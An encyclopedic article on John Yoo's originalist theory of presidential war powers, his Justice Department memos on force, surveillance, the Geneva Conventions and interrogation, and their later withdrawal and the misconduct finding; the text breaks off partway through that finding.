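# John Yoo: Justice Department lawyer, Berkeley law professor and writer on war technology

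## Education, clerkships and the theory of presidential war powers, 1985 to 2001

John Yoo (born 1967) is an American constitutional lawyer who joined the law faculty of the University of California, Berkeley in 1993 and served in the Justice Department from 2001 to 2003. There he wrote legal opinions on the detention, surveillance and interrogation of terrorism suspects. Critics regard the opinions as a licence for torture, but Yoo has defended them ever since as a sound interpretation of a president's wartime authority. He had published much of that interpretation as a junior professor, five years before the attacks of September 11, 2001.

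Yoo finished school in Philadelphia in 1985 and went to Harvard, where he studied American history and wrote a senior thesis on the foreign policy of Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson. He received his BA in 1989 and a law degree from Yale in 1992. From 1992 to 1993 he clerked for (was a legal assistant to) Judge Laurence Silberman of the federal appeals court in Washington. Berkeley appointed him as a professor in 1993. While on the faculty, he returned to Washington to clerk for Justice Clarence Thomas at the Supreme Court from 1994 to 1995 and serve as general counsel of the Senate Judiciary Committee from 1995 to 1996. In the Senate post he advised on constitutional issues and judicial nominations, according to the author's note in Claremont Review of Books' *John Yoo*. He published the article that made his name in 1996.

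### How the Constitution divides war powers

Article I of the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, grant "letters of marque and reprisal" (licences for private ships to attack and seize foreign vessels), raise armies on money voted for no more than two years at a time, maintain a navy, write the rules for the forces and provide for calling out the militia. Article II vests "the executive power" in a president and makes the president commander in chief. Neither article explicitly states who may order the first attack. Mortenson, in *Executive Power and the Discipline of History*, calls the constitutional text on foreign affairs and national security "cryptic, elusive, and in some cases entirely absent."

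Much of the dispute is about one change of wording. An early draft at the Philadelphia Convention gave Congress the power to "make" war. On August 17, 1787, Charles Pinckney objected that a legislature would act too slowly in an emergency. The convention then passed a motion by James Madison and Elbridge Gerry to replace "make" with "declare," leaving the executive "the power to repel sudden attacks."

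Most scholars take this to mean that Congress decides on every war the United States begins, while the president may fight back when someone else begins one. Louis Fisher, in *Unchecked Presidential Wars* (2000), lists several authorities for that view, including the constitutional scholar John Hart Ely, who held that all wars, big or small, "had to be legislatively authorized." Yoo acknowledged that the view was widely held, and in *War, Responsibility, and the Age of Terrorism* (2004) he credited Ely's book on the subject with crystallizing a generation's thinking.

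### The 1996 article

"The Continuation of Politics by Other Means: The Original Understanding of War Powers" filled 139 pages of the California Law Review, with 625 footnotes. Yoo is an originalist, someone who believes the Constitution means what it meant to the people who adopted it. His argument that the founders themselves supported the president's side was new. Earlier defenders of presidential war-making had relied on two centuries of practice, a kind of argument that, as The American Interest's *Originalist Sin* (2006) pointed out, they could not stand in debates over abortion or the death penalty.

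Yoo starts with eighteenth-century Britain, where the king began and ran wars, while Parliament decided whether to fund them and could impeach his ministers. He argues that Americans knew this arrangement from their own colonial and state governments and carried it over into the Constitution. He concludes that the war clauses are "best understood as an adoption, rather than a rejection" of the British approach.

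Yoo therefore reads "declare" narrowly. He argues that a declaration cannot have been what started a war, because European powers of the period often fought without one. Instead, it set the legal relationship between the two countries and their citizens. Yoo compares it to a declaratory judgment, in which a court states the parties' legal position without ordering anyone to do anything. On this view, the Declare War Clause gives Congress a judicial power, and the change from "make" to "declare" took the decision to fight away from Congress. Yoo repeats the argument in the book version, *The Powers of War and Peace* (2005). Cass Sunstein's review in The New Republic, *The 9/11 Constitution*, quotes him as writing that a declaration "recognizes a state of affairs" and does not authorize anyone to create it.

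Yoo argues from the Constitution's wording that the president holds the power to start a war. Article I grants Congress the legislative powers "herein granted," while Article II grants the president "the executive power," with no such limit. Yoo infers that the president has every power considered executive in the eighteenth century unless the Constitution assigns it elsewhere. He counts starting a war among these powers because it had belonged to the British crown, and he argues that the Constitution gave Congress only the powers to declare war and fund it. He likewise reads the title of commander in chief as carrying over the crown's military authority. In the Heritage Foundation's *Energy in the Executive*, Yoo explains the reason for this arrangement by arguing that war requires speed, decisiveness and secrecy, which only a president can supply.

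Congress's control of funding keeps this from being a theory of unlimited presidential power. A president cannot fight without soldiers, ships and money, all of which come from Congress. In the 1996 article, Yoo argued that Congress can oppose a president's war only through funding and impeachment. He answered the objection that legislatures dislike cutting off troops already in the field by attributing this to a "failure of political will" that has no bearing on the law. Under his theory, courts stay out of the dispute altogether. His 2005 book describes the result as a "flexible system" with no fixed procedure for going to war, in which the two branches cooperate or compete as they choose.

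Yoo's statement in the article that under the clause a president "could not unilaterally take the nation into a total war" fits badly with the rest of the article, and Fisher treats it as a retreat. If a declaration only labels a war that already exists, it is hard to see why a large war should need one more than a small war does. Yoo's 2002 reply to his critics may resolve this by adding that a declaration also triggers the government's wartime authorities at home, which a total war would require, unlike a limited bombing campaign.

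### An air campaign without authorization

Kosovo in 1999 is a good test because Congress voted on nearly every version of the question. Yoo recounts in *Kosovo, War Powers, and the Multilateral Future* (2000) that in March President Clinton ordered 31,000 American service members into air operations against Serbia to stop the "ethnic cleansing" of Albanians in Kosovo. On March 23 the Senate voted 58 to 41 to support air strikes, but it did so in a concurrent resolution, which never goes to the president for signature and has no legal force. The bombing began the next day. On April 28 the House voted 427 to 2 against declaring war and 290 to 139 against ordering the forces out. A measure to authorize the air campaign failed on a 213 to 213 tie. The House also voted 249 to 180 to bar money for ground troops unless Congress first approved them.

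Under Yoo's theory, Clinton needed nothing from Congress to send the first aircraft. The 427 to 2 vote left the legal relations between the two countries unchanged and did not affect the legality of the bombing. The tied vote had no legal effect either, because the campaign needed no authorization. If both chambers had enacted a ban on funds for the campaign, Clinton would have had to stop. Without such a ban, the campaign was lawful as long as the money lasted.

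Under the rival reading, the exception for sudden attacks does not apply because Serbia had not attacked the United States. Clinton therefore needed a statute or a joint resolution before the first sortie, and the tie in the House meant that he had no authority. Fisher draws this conclusion, writing that Clinton "operated against the Constitution and without any statutory support."

On the rival view, the president needs a majority in each chamber, so a 213 to 213 tie is a defeat. On Yoo's view, opponents of a war need a majority to pass a bill cutting off its funds, and the president can veto that bill. Overriding the veto takes two thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators when everyone votes, so 34 senators are enough to keep the war going.

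In 1973 majorities in both chambers voted to end funding for the war in Southeast Asia, but Nixon vetoed the bill and the override failed. The eventual compromise let the bombing of Cambodia continue for another forty-five days. A federal judge who heard a challenge to that bombing wrote that the support of "one-third plus one of either House" cannot be enough for a president to conduct a war. In the interview *Jeh Johnson on Presidential War Powers*, Johnson, a former general counsel of the Pentagon, counts defunding as a real legal restraint but says that it too must go to the president for approval or veto.

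Writing about the 1991 war against Iraq, Yoo argued that Congress had to do "nothing" to check the president, since a president who asks for money and does not get it has lost. Fisher replies that billions of dollars in approved funds are unspent at any moment, that presidents can move money between accounts, and that an old statute, the Feed and Forage Act, lets the military incur certain expenses before Congress has funded them. He gives the 1995 Bosnia deployment as an example. Yoo had written that Clinton already had funding for it, but according to Fisher, Congress had appropriated nothing for it and the administration took several billion dollars from other accounts. Yoo's check works well if a country must raise an army each time it wants to fight, but much less well if it keeps a large army permanently funded.

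### Ramsey, Fisher and Yoo's answers

The most damaging reply to Yoo comes from a fellow originalist, Michael Ramsey. In *Textualism and War Powers* (2002), Ramsey found that in eighteenth-century usage nations could "declare" war either by proclamation or simply by attacking. An armed attack meant to settle a dispute by force created a state of war whether or not anyone had announced it. He argued that the power to declare war therefore covers both, so a president who launches such an attack uses a power that belongs to Congress. Ramsey also found it odd that, on Yoo's reading, the framers would give the announcement to a deliberative assembly and the decision to the officer who normally speaks for the country.

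Ramsey concedes, however, that presidents need no authorization for uses of force that do not create a state of war, even if they make war more likely. A president would presumably need authorization for weeks of bombing, but not for moving a fleet closer to a hostile coast. Ramsey also called Yoo's article "the most powerful modern indictment of the conventional academic view."

Yoo responded in *War and the Constitutional Text* (2002) that Ramsey had left out much of the context in which the framers worked. He pointed to Article I, Section 10, which forbids the states to "engage in War" without the consent of Congress. The framers therefore had a broader phrase available and did not use it when they wrote Congress's own power. He added that where the Constitution requires a set procedure, as it does for passing a statute, the text lists the steps, and it lists none for going to war. Ramsey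 replied, according to the summary in Georgetown Law's *Related Citations*, that formal proclamations served mainly a rhetorical and communicative purpose, not a legal one. If that is right, the comparison with a declaratory judgment loses its basis. The contrast with Section 10 helps Yoo only if "declare" had a narrow meaning, which Ramsey disputes.

Fisher's case rests on what the founders said. James Wilson told the Philadelphia Convention that the British monarch's prerogatives were no proper guide to the executive power, because some of them, including war and peace, were legislative. At the Pennsylvania ratifying convention, Wilson promised that no "single man" could involve the country in war, since the legislature held the power to declare it. Yoo dealt with the Pennsylvania speech in a footnote and called Wilson's views "exceptional rather than typical." President Washington wrote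 in 1793 that no major offensive expedition could go ahead until Congress had deliberated and authorized it. According to *John Yoo's War Powers* (2012), a severely critical essay by the Stanford law professor Janet Cooper Alexander, Yoo later explained that Washington must have meant only that Congress would have to pay.

Defenders of presidential power have a more general answer, according to a Heritage Foundation survey of the debate. They discount statements that founders made after ratification, and they find nobody in the ratification debates who treated the Declare War Clause as a significant check on the executive; speakers looked to Congress's control of the army and its funding. This argument answers Washington's letter but not Wilson's Pennsylvania speech, which was part of the ratification debates.

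Yoo's view has stronger support in practice since 1789. The Claremont Review of Books' *The War over the War Powers* quotes his count that the United States has committed forces to hostilities abroad at least 125 times and declared war in only five of those cases. James Ho and Yoo (2011) add in *The Sword and the Purse (Part 1)* that the War of 1812 was the only one of the five in which a declaration began the fighting.

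The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because Congress has often authorized wars by statute without declaring them. Yoo likes to cite the naval war with France that began in 1798. Congress passed about two dozen laws authorizing it, and in *Little v. Barreme* (1804) the Supreme Court held that one of them prevailed over a presidential order to seize ships sailing from French ports. Saikrishna Prakash goes further in *Exhuming the Seemingly Moribund Declaration of War*, arguing that any congressional authorization of a war is a declaration of war, whatever the document is called. Yoo and Robert Delahunty, a former colleague at the Justice Department, had answered Prakash's earlier reading of "declare" by citing the "small wars" of early American history, as the Legal History Blog noted in *Delahunty and Yoo on Making War* (2007). Fisher grants that presidents acted alone many times before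 1950, but says they acted mostly against pirates and bandits, and on too small a scale to be a good precedent for Korea or Kosovo.

The critics seem to have the stronger case on the founding. Yoo has to explain away too many plain statements, and his account of "declare" depends on a narrow usage that Ramsey has seriously undercut. The two sides disagree surprisingly little about what presidents have done since Korea. Fisher wrote in 2000 that the framers' system was "in tatters," and Ruhl (2026), in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers*, argues that congressional silence and judicial retreat have in effect let the presidency take over the power to declare war. Both deplore a system that looks much like the one Yoo says the framers intended.

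### What was in print before July 2001

Yoo published the core of the theory before he entered the government. Stephen Holmes, a hostile reviewer, wrote in The Nation that Yoo had developed it in law journal articles before George W. Bush took office and later expanded them into the 2005 book, which also covers treaties. The exchange with Ramsey took place in 2002, when Yoo was already at the Justice Department.

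Two parts of Yoo's earlier record are hard to reconcile with his later positions. In a 2000 talk at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he said that Clinton's foreign policy had undermined the rule of law. One of his examples was the administration's expansive view of executive war powers and its eagerness to send troops without congressional approval, according to *More on John Yoo's Criticism of the Clinton Administration*, a post on the Volokh Conspiracy law blog. By the logic of Yoo's own 1996 article, Clinton did not need that approval. The article was also milder than its reputation. It described two branches able to check each other's designs, and even Alexander grants that Yoo did not explicitly claim there that a statute limiting the president's military decisions would be unconstitutional, a claim he made later in the opinions he wrote in office.

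Yoo joined the Office of Legal Counsel (OLC) in July 2001 as a deputy assistant attorney general. The office, which dates from 1934, drafts the attorney general's legal opinions, answers legal questions from the White House and the agencies, and reviews executive orders before the president signs them. William Rehnquist and Antonin Scalia both ran it before they joined the Supreme Court. The rest of the executive branch treats its written opinions as binding unless the attorney general or the president overrules them. Alexander writes that Yoo's reputation in national security law, which the 1996 article had done much to build, gave him almost complete freedom in drafting the office's opinions on the subject.

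## The Justice Department memos, 2001 to 2003

Yoo was one of several deputies under the assistant attorney general who heads OLC. After September 11 he took on most of the office's work on war and terrorism, and he later wrote that few other political appointees in the department dealt with national security. He also belonged to a group of five lawyers who called themselves the War Council. The others were Alberto Gonzales, the White House counsel; Timothy Flanigan, Gonzales's deputy; David Addington, counsel to Vice President Dick Cheney; and William Haynes, general counsel of the Defense Department. Jack Goldsmith, who took over OLC in October 2003, wrote in his memoir *The Terror Presidency* that the group met every few weeks to plan legal policy, sometimes to keep other agencies' lawyers out of it. John Bellinger, legal adviser at the National Security Council, was excluded and confronted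 Yoo about it. Bellinger did not know that some of the opinions existed.

Requests from Gonzales or Flanigan were normal for OLC. But Yoo was helping to plan policies and then giving binding advice on whether they were legal. Most of the opinions below went to another member of the group.

### Military force abroad and at home

Flanigan asked how far the president could go in responding to the attacks. Yoo answered on September 25, 2001, in a Justice Department memo, *The President's Constitutional Authority to Conduct Military Operations Against Terrorists*, which he signed alone. Much of it restates his theory of war powers, citing his own 1996 article. He added recent cases in which presidents had ordered attacks on their own authority: Reagan's air strike on Libya in 1986 and Clinton's missile strikes on Iraq in 1993 and on Afghanistan and Sudan in 1998.

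On September 14 Congress had authorized force against those who planned, committed or aided the attacks and against those who harbored them. Yoo conceded that this authorization was "somewhat narrower" than the power he was claiming. He concluded that the president could also strike terrorist groups with no demonstrable link to September 11, and the states that supported them, before they attacked. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Index of Bush-Era OLC Memoranda Relating to Interrogation, Detention, Rendition and/or Surveillance* (2009) quotes him as placing the power to start hostilities "exclusively" with the president.

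Yoo still accepted that Congress controlled funding, but he now argued that it could not use the War Powers Resolution, a 1973 law that sets time limits on unauthorized hostilities, to end a president's response to an attack. He wrote in the Justice Department opinion that no statute could "place any limits" on the president's judgment of the threat or on the amount, method and timing of the force used.

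The wider claim hardly mattered for the invasion of Afghanistan, since the United States had been attacked and Congress had voted to authorize force. The precedents support the claim only weakly, because all of them were brief strikes, not open-ended wars. Yoo and Robert Delahunty, then special counsel at OLC, published the same argument for a general legal readership as *The President's Constitutional Authority to Conduct Military Operations Against Terrorist Organizations*.

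Gonzales and Haynes asked whether the Posse Comitatus Act, which restricts the use of soldiers as police, barred using troops inside the United States, and what constitutional standards applied. Yoo and Delahunty answered on October 23 in the Office of Legal Counsel's *Authority for Use of Military Force to Combat Terrorist Activities* (2001). They reasoned that soldiers sent against terrorists serve a military purpose, not a police one, so the Act does not apply. For similar reasons, they concluded that domestic military operations against terrorists "generally would not be subject to the constraints" of the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. They also suggested that military necessity might override freedom of speech and of the press.

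Under this opinion, the amendment's protection depends almost entirely on whether an operation counts as military, which the president decides. If soldiers broke into a flat in Chicago looking for a bomb-maker, the tenant would generally lose that protection, even if the soldiers did exactly what police officers would do.

### Warrantless surveillance

The legal basis for the National Security Agency's warrantless surveillance was an opinion that Yoo wrote for Attorney General John Ashcroft on November 2, 2001. It addressed whether the agency could intercept communications into and out of the United States without court orders, as President Bush had authorized it to do in October. Some accounts mistakenly treat the October opinion as the legal basis.

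The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 requires an order from a special court for this kind of surveillance, and Congress had made the Act's procedures the only lawful way to conduct it. Yoo reasoned that a law restricting the president's collection of intelligence in wartime would violate Article II of the Constitution, so he read the Act as not restricting it. He also concluded that the searches were reasonable under the Fourth Amendment.

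Congress had considered war when it wrote the Act, which allows fifteen days of surveillance without a court order after a declaration of war. This is awkward for Yoo in particular, since he said in his 2002 reply to Ramsey that declarations matter because they trigger the government's wartime powers at home. The Act provided such a power, but it had a time limit and Congress had not declared war.

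### The Geneva Conventions

By January 2002 the military was bringing prisoners from Afghanistan to the naval base at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba. Haynes asked which laws of armed conflict protected them. The answer had criminal consequences because the War Crimes Act then made violations of Common Article 3 a federal crime. That article, which appears in all four Geneva Conventions, requires humane treatment of prisoners in conflicts "not of an international character."

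Yoo and Delahunty sent Haynes a draft on January 9. They argued that al Qaeda could not be a party to the conventions or claim their protection because it was not a state. They read Common Article 3 as covering only civil wars, not a worldwide fight with a terrorist group. As for the Taliban, they argued that Afghanistan had become a failed state, so the president could suspend the conventions toward it. Jay Bybee, by then the head of OLC, signed the final version on January 22.

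William Taft, the State Department's legal adviser, had replied to the draft within two days. He called its factual assumptions and legal analysis "seriously flawed," and pointed out that the United States had held tens of thousands of prisoners in earlier wars without repudiating the conventions. Secretary of State Colin Powell then asked Bush to reconsider. On February 7 Bush accepted the State Department's position that the conventions applied to the war with the Taliban, but he denied Taliban fighters prisoner-of-war status and adopted OLC's view that Common Article 3 protected neither them nor al-Qaeda.

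The Supreme Court rejected that view in *Hamdan v. Rumsfeld* (2006), a challenge by Osama bin Laden's former driver to his trial before a military commission. The Court held, five to three, that "not of an international character" means any conflict that is not between nations, so Common Article 3 covers the conflict with al Qaeda. It also said that a president may not disregard limits that Congress has properly set under its own war powers, which contradicts much of what Yoo had written in office. But the federal appeals court in Washington had accepted Yoo's reading of the article, and the three dissenters, including Justice Thomas, would have deferred to the president.

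### The torture statute

The interrogation memos, which critics call the "torture memos," began with the capture of Abu Zubaydah in a raid in Faisalabad, Pakistan, in late March 2002. The CIA regarded him as a senior al Qaeda leader. Two FBI agents questioned him by building rapport, and he identified Khalid Sheikh Mohammed as the planner of September 11. The CIA believed he was holding back and wanted to use harsher methods, but its lawyers worried about the torture statute, which makes it a crime for officials to torture prisoners outside the United States. Michael Chertoff, head of the Justice Department's criminal division, refused to promise in advance that nobody would be prosecuted, so the agency's best remaining protection was a favorable OLC opinion.

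Yoo ran the project and drafted the opinions with a junior lawyer. Patrick Philbin, a fellow deputy, reviewed them. Bybee edited several drafts and signed two opinions late on August 1, 2002. He addressed the longer one, *Standards of Conduct for Interrogation under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2340-2340A* (Bybee, 2002), to Gonzales and advised him that the statute reaches "only extreme acts."

The statute defines torture as an act "specifically intended to inflict severe physical or mental pain or suffering," but it does not define "severe." The first draft, in April, relied on dictionaries, which defined the word as something like "hard to endure." In May Yoo asked the junior lawyer whether it appeared in other federal laws. The next draft cited several statutes on health benefits. These define an emergency as a condition with symptoms, "including severe pain," so acute that a sensible layperson would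 expect serious harm to health, bodily function or an organ without prompt treatment. The drafters inferred from this that pain is severe only at the level that accompanies an injury such as "death, organ failure, or serious impairment of body functions."

The benefits statutes do not support this inference. Under them, severe pain is a reason to go to the hospital, where the doctors may find nothing dangerous. A kidney stone can be agonizing without destroying the kidney. The drafters also made the wording more extreme, since the passage Bybee quotes refers to serious "jeopardy" and "dysfunction," not death or organ failure. Philbin told Yoo at the time that the comparison gave interrogators no useful guidance, because no identifiable level of pain precedes organ failure. The Office of Legal Counsel withdrew the opinion in 2004, after questions about this definition and many other parts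 of the opinion.

The drafters had better support for the general idea that torture is an extreme category, though none of that support requires a standard of organ failure. The UN Convention against Torture, which the statute implements, separates torture from "cruel, inhuman or degrading" treatment and requires criminal penalties only for torture. The Reagan administration had told the Senate that torture meant "excruciating and agonizing" pain, but the first Bush administration dropped that phrase after critics said it set the bar too high. Bybee also relied on *Ireland v. United Kingdom* (1978), in which the European Court of Human Rights found that five British techniques, including hooding, noise and sleep deprivation, were inhuman and degrading but not torture.

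#### Intent and mental harm

On intent, the drafters held that severe pain must be the interrogator's "precise objective," and that knowing it will result is not enough. They borrowed an example from the Supreme Court in which a man robs a bank at gunpoint and dawdles, hoping to be arrested and treated for alcoholism. He knowingly takes the money but does not intend to keep it, so he lacks the specific intent to steal. By the same logic, an interrogator who causes agony to get information might say that the information was his aim. Bybee added that a jury would in all likelihood infer intent if the interrogator knew that severe pain would result. He also wrote that an honest belief that it would not result is a defense, even if the belief is unreasonable.

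Philbin objected that the passage could be read as excusing anyone who hurt a prisoner to get information. Chertoff thought it might be correct "in law school" but told Yoo he would not want to defend a case before a jury on that basis.

The statute defines mental suffering separately, as "prolonged mental harm" resulting from one of four kinds of act, such as a threat of imminent death. The memo interpreted "prolonged" as lasting for months or even years. It also required that the interrogator intend the lasting harm, not merely the threat. According to the memo, an interrogator could rebut a claim of such intent by showing that he had consulted experts or reviewed past experience before starting.

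#### The commander in chief

The next argument would apply even to interrogation that was clearly torture. The drafters reasoned that questioning captured enemies is part of running a military campaign, which the Constitution gives to the president. Bybee concluded that Congress may "no more regulate" such questioning than it may direct troop movements on a battlefield. Because courts read statutes to avoid constitutional problems, the drafters read the torture statute as not covering interrogations under the commander-in-chief power. They added that even if Congress had meant to cover them, the Justice Department could not prosecute. They cited as precedent a 1984 OLC opinion that the department could not prosecute an official for withholding documents from Congress when the president had claimed executive privilege over them.

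A president's claim to keep documents confidential is very different from a claim to authorize torture. The analogy with troop movements also leaves out the clause of Article I that lets Congress make rules for the armed forces. A ban on torturing prisoners looks much more like one of those rules than like a tactical order to take a hill.

This section and the one on defenses were added late. On July 15 Yoo told the junior lawyer to add a footnote saying that the opinion would not address either subject. The next day the two of them met Gonzales at the White House, and afterwards they began writing both sections. Philbin urged Yoo to take them out and recalled him replying, "They want it in there." Yoo recalled that he, Bybee and Philbin had thought the opinion incomplete without them. Addington testified in 2008 that when Yoo outlined the topics to him and Gonzales, he told Yoo he was glad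 they were being addressed. Despite his misgivings, Philbin told Bybee that he could sign the opinion, because he considered the disputed passages unnecessary to the result.

#### Necessity and self-defense

The last part of the opinion discusses how an interrogator on trial could use the necessity defense, which excuses a crime that prevents a greater harm. In criminal law textbooks, the defense covers even killing one person to save two. According to the opinion, it grows stronger as officials become more certain that the prisoner has information and as the expected attack becomes more likely and larger. Bybee wrote that any harm done in an interrogation would "pale to insignificance" compared with another September 11.

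The Convention against Torture states that no exceptional circumstances, including war, may justify torture. The memo's drafters relied on this clause to argue that Israel's Supreme Court could not have thought the methods before it were torture, because it had left interrogators a possible necessity defense. A few pages later, they allowed that defense for torture itself, on the ground that Congress had left the clause out of the statute. It seems more likely that Congress saw no need to repeat the clause, since it passed the statute to carry out the treaty.

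Self-defense was harder to apply, because a prisoner in a cell is not attacking anyone. The junior lawyer called it "wholly implausible" in her early notes, though she later changed her mind. The drafters argued that a terrorist who helped plan an attack is to blame for the danger and may be hurt to stop it, a view they took from the legal philosopher Michael Moore. They added that an interrogator could invoke the nation's right to self-defense as well as an individual's.

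### Ten techniques for one prisoner

The CIA mainly needed to know which interrogation methods it could legally use on Abu Zubaydah. The second opinion of August 1, *Interrogation of al Qaeda Operative* (Bybee 2002), approved ten techniques. It was addressed to John Rizzo, the agency's acting general counsel, and Yoo and the junior lawyer had again prepared the draft. The mildest technique was the "attention grasp," seizing the prisoner by the collar. Others included slapping him, slamming him into a flexible false wall, shutting him in a box, putting a harmless insect in the box with him, stress positions, and up to eleven days without sleep.

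The tenth technique was the waterboard. Interrogators strap the prisoner to a bench with his feet raised, put a cloth over his mouth and nose, and pour water on it, restricting his breathing for 20 to 40 seconds. The drafters concluded that this caused no severe physical pain, and because they treated "pain or suffering" as a single concept, they did not consider the distress separately. They accepted that the feeling of drowning was a threat of imminent death, one of the acts on the statute's list. They considered the technique lawful only because they expected it to cause no prolonged mental harm and believed that interrogators who had checked the evidence would honestly expect none either.

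The evidence came mainly from a military program that trains American personnel to resist interrogation. The CIA reported that trainees had been waterboarded without lasting psychological damage. But trainees know they are on a course that will end. The program's manual also told instructors to ease off before a student began to feel helpless, while the CIA's aim with Abu Zubaydah was to break his resistance.

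Bybee's approval covered only the facts the CIA had supplied, and the agency had to come back if it wanted to change or add techniques. Yoo himself signed a third document that day, an Office of Legal Counsel letter to Gonzales. He advised that the country's duties under the Convention against Torture went no further than the statute, and that the International Criminal Court could not prosecute interrogations that complied with the statute.

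### The Pentagon opinion and Alberto Mora

On December 2, 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld approved methods for the military's own interrogations at Guantánamo, including stress positions, hooding, isolation and the use of phobias, "such as fear of dogs." Two weeks later Navy investigators told Alberto Mora, the Navy's general counsel, that interrogators were abusing prisoners. Mora (2004) recounts in *Statement for the Record* that he went to Haynes twice and argued that some of the methods, alone or in combination, could amount to torture. He cited the same *Ireland* case as OLC but drew the opposite lesson, because the British techniques had been illegal whether or not the court called them torture. On January 15, 2003, he threatened to put his objections in a signed memorandum, and Rumsfeld suspended the methods that day.

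Rumsfeld then set up a working group of Pentagon lawyers and officials to recommend new rules, and Haynes asked Yoo for an opinion to guide it. A draft reached the group in January. Yoo signed the final version, *Military Interrogation of Alien Unlawful Combatants Held Outside the United States* (Yoo, 2003), which is dated March 14. Bybee had been ready to sign it, but the Senate had just confirmed him as a federal judge, and Yoo persuaded him not to.

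Yoo reused nearly all of the August opinion and extended it. He concluded that the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process did not protect foreign prisoners held abroad, and that the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment protected only people being punished for crimes. He also concluded that ordinary federal laws against assault and maiming did not apply to properly authorized military interrogations, and that the torture statute did not apply at Guantánamo. Unlike the CIA opinion, which had covered ten listed techniques and one man, Yoo's new opinion did not list specific techniques.

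Mora's main complaint was that the draft set "no boundaries to action," as he told Mary Walker, the Air Force general counsel who led the group. He told her it was "virtually useless as guidance." He also thought Yoo had the commander-in-chief power wrong because Yoo ignored the 1952 *Youngstown* case, in which Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. Yoo knew the passage, since in September 2001 he had quoted the other half of it, about the strength of a president who has the support of Congress.

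On February 6 Yoo came to Mora's office. Mora asked whether the president could order torture, and Yoo answered "Yes." When Mora objected, Yoo replied that he was stating the law and that Mora was describing a policy the administration might want to adopt. Mora asked where he could have that discussion, and Yoo said he didn't know, but perhaps there in the Pentagon.

Mora had told Haynes that if a prisoner knew of an imminent nuclear attack on an American city, he would probably use torture himself and face the consequences, but that he would not change the law to permit it. This position is a real alternative to Yoo's necessity argument, because an interrogator who expects to answer for using torture has a strong reason to be sure it is necessary.

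Others in the group shared Mora's doubts. Some members told the junior lawyer that the sections on presidential power and necessity were too broad, and Major General Thomas Romig, the Army's top uniformed lawyer, warned that the approach would put captured American soldiers at greater risk. Yoo treated most of the criticism as a disagreement about policy. Philbin never concurred in the March opinion. He worried that it might lead the Pentagon to approve further methods, and Yoo assured him that the Pentagon would use only a limited set that raised no legal concerns.

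Walker rejected Mora's warning, and Mora recalls that the group's leaders began turning down contributions that did not match OLC's advice. Mora urged Haynes to shelve the report for good. The group completed it on April 4, 2003, and included large parts of Yoo's opinion, but nobody sent Mora the final version, and he came to assume it had never been finished.

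## Withdrawal of the memos, the misconduct inquiry and the lawsuit, 2003 to 2014

Yoo left the Justice Department in May 2003 and returned to Berkeley. The White House had wanted him to succeed Bybee as head of OLC, but Ashcroft thought Yoo was too close to it. The job went to Jack Goldsmith, a compromise candidate who was on friendly terms with Yoo. Within nine months Goldsmith had withdrawn two of the opinions Yoo had drafted. The fullest account is *Investigation into the Office of Legal Counsel's Memoranda* (2009), by the Office of Professional Responsibility (OPR), which investigates misconduct by the department's lawyers. The inquiry took nearly five years.

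### Goldsmith's withdrawals

In November 2003 Goldsmith read Yoo's surveillance opinions, found serious problems, and asked Philbin for any other OLC opinions that might be unsound. Philbin gave him the March 2003 opinion for the Pentagon. Goldsmith called it a "blank check," because the Pentagon could use it to approve new interrogation methods without asking OLC again. In late December he telephoned Haynes and told him to stop relying on it.

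In drafts of a replacement, he rejected the organ-failure standard as "misleading and unhelpful." He wrote that the claim that Congress could not regulate wartime interrogation went too far "to the point of being wrong," since Article I lets Congress punish offenses against the law of nations. Yoo had also contradicted his own office by concluding that the torture statute did not apply to the military in wartime. An OLC opinion that Bybee signed a year earlier had said that it covered military personnel.

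Goldsmith did not object to the 24 methods the Pentagon was actually using, and the Pentagon had never needed such a broad opinion to justify them. In April 2004 he cleared the four most sensitive, which included insulting a prisoner's pride and isolating him for up to 30 days.

The Washington Post published the longer August 2002 opinion on its website on June 13, 2004. The White House asked Goldsmith to reaffirm it. He could not, because he had already rejected the same analysis in the Pentagon opinion, and on June 15 he told Ashcroft that the department should withdraw it. He submitted his resignation the next day. The secret approval of ten techniques for the CIA remained in effect, although Goldsmith had advised the agency to suspend waterboarding after its inspector general questioned how interrogators were using it.

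### Levin's replacement and the disavowals of 2009

Daniel Levin, who became acting head of OLC that summer, recalled his reaction to the August 2002 opinion as "this is insane, who wrote this?" His replacement opinion, which the department published on December 30, 2004, dropped the sections on the commander-in-chief power and criminal defenses and rejected the comparison with organ failure. Levin thought the old opinion's reasoning on intent would excuse a man who hit a prisoner with a hammer, knowing it would hurt, as long as he did it to make the prisoner talk.

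Yoo replied in *War by Other Means* (2006), his book on his time in government. He argued that Congress had defined torture narrowly and that officials needed to know where the line was. He dismissed Levin's opinion as a political maneuver that blurred the definition and changed nothing in practice. He had some evidence that it changed nothing, since Levin wrote in a footnote that none of the office's earlier conclusions on the treatment of detainees would be different under the new standards. Levin had also told the CIA in August 2004 that it could lawfully waterboard another prisoner, though he called the question "close and difficult." In May 2005 Levin's successor, Steven Bradbury, approved thirteen techniques, including waterboarding.

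But Levin and Bradbury reached those answers without claiming that the president could set the statute aside. They also asked about facts that Yoo's team had left out. Levin, who had undergone waterboarding to see what it was like, was surprised that nobody at OLC had asked how interrogators kept prisoners awake for days. The CIA told him that it typically shackled them upright, naked except for a diaper, with their hands chained to the ceiling.

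OLC disowned more of the constitutional theory on January 15, 2009, five days before President Bush left office. Bradbury wrote in a memorandum for the files that several opinions from 2001 to 2003 on the powers of Congress and the president no longer reflected the office's views and had not "for some years." He rejected the claim that Congress could not regulate the interrogation of captured enemies. A week later President Obama signed Executive Order 13491, which barred officials from relying on any Justice Department interpretation of interrogation law issued between September 11, 2001, and his inauguration. It also limited all agencies, including the CIA, to the methods in the Army's interrogation manual.

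### The misconduct finding

OPR opened its inquiry in October 2004 at the request of Frank Wolf, a Republican congressman. The investigators could not compel testimony from people outside the department, and Ashcroft, Addington and Flanigan gave no interviews. Most of Yoo's email records had been deleted and could not be recovered.

In July 2009 they concluded that Yoo had committed "intentional professional misconduct" by violating his duty to give "thorough, objective, and candid legal advice." They found that Bybee had recklessly disregarded the same duty. They based the finding against Yoo on what he had known when he wrote:

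- **Presidential power.** Yoo knew that his was a minority view and did not tell his client so. He also knew that the section could become a general immunity unless it required a direct order from the president, but he did not state that requirement there.
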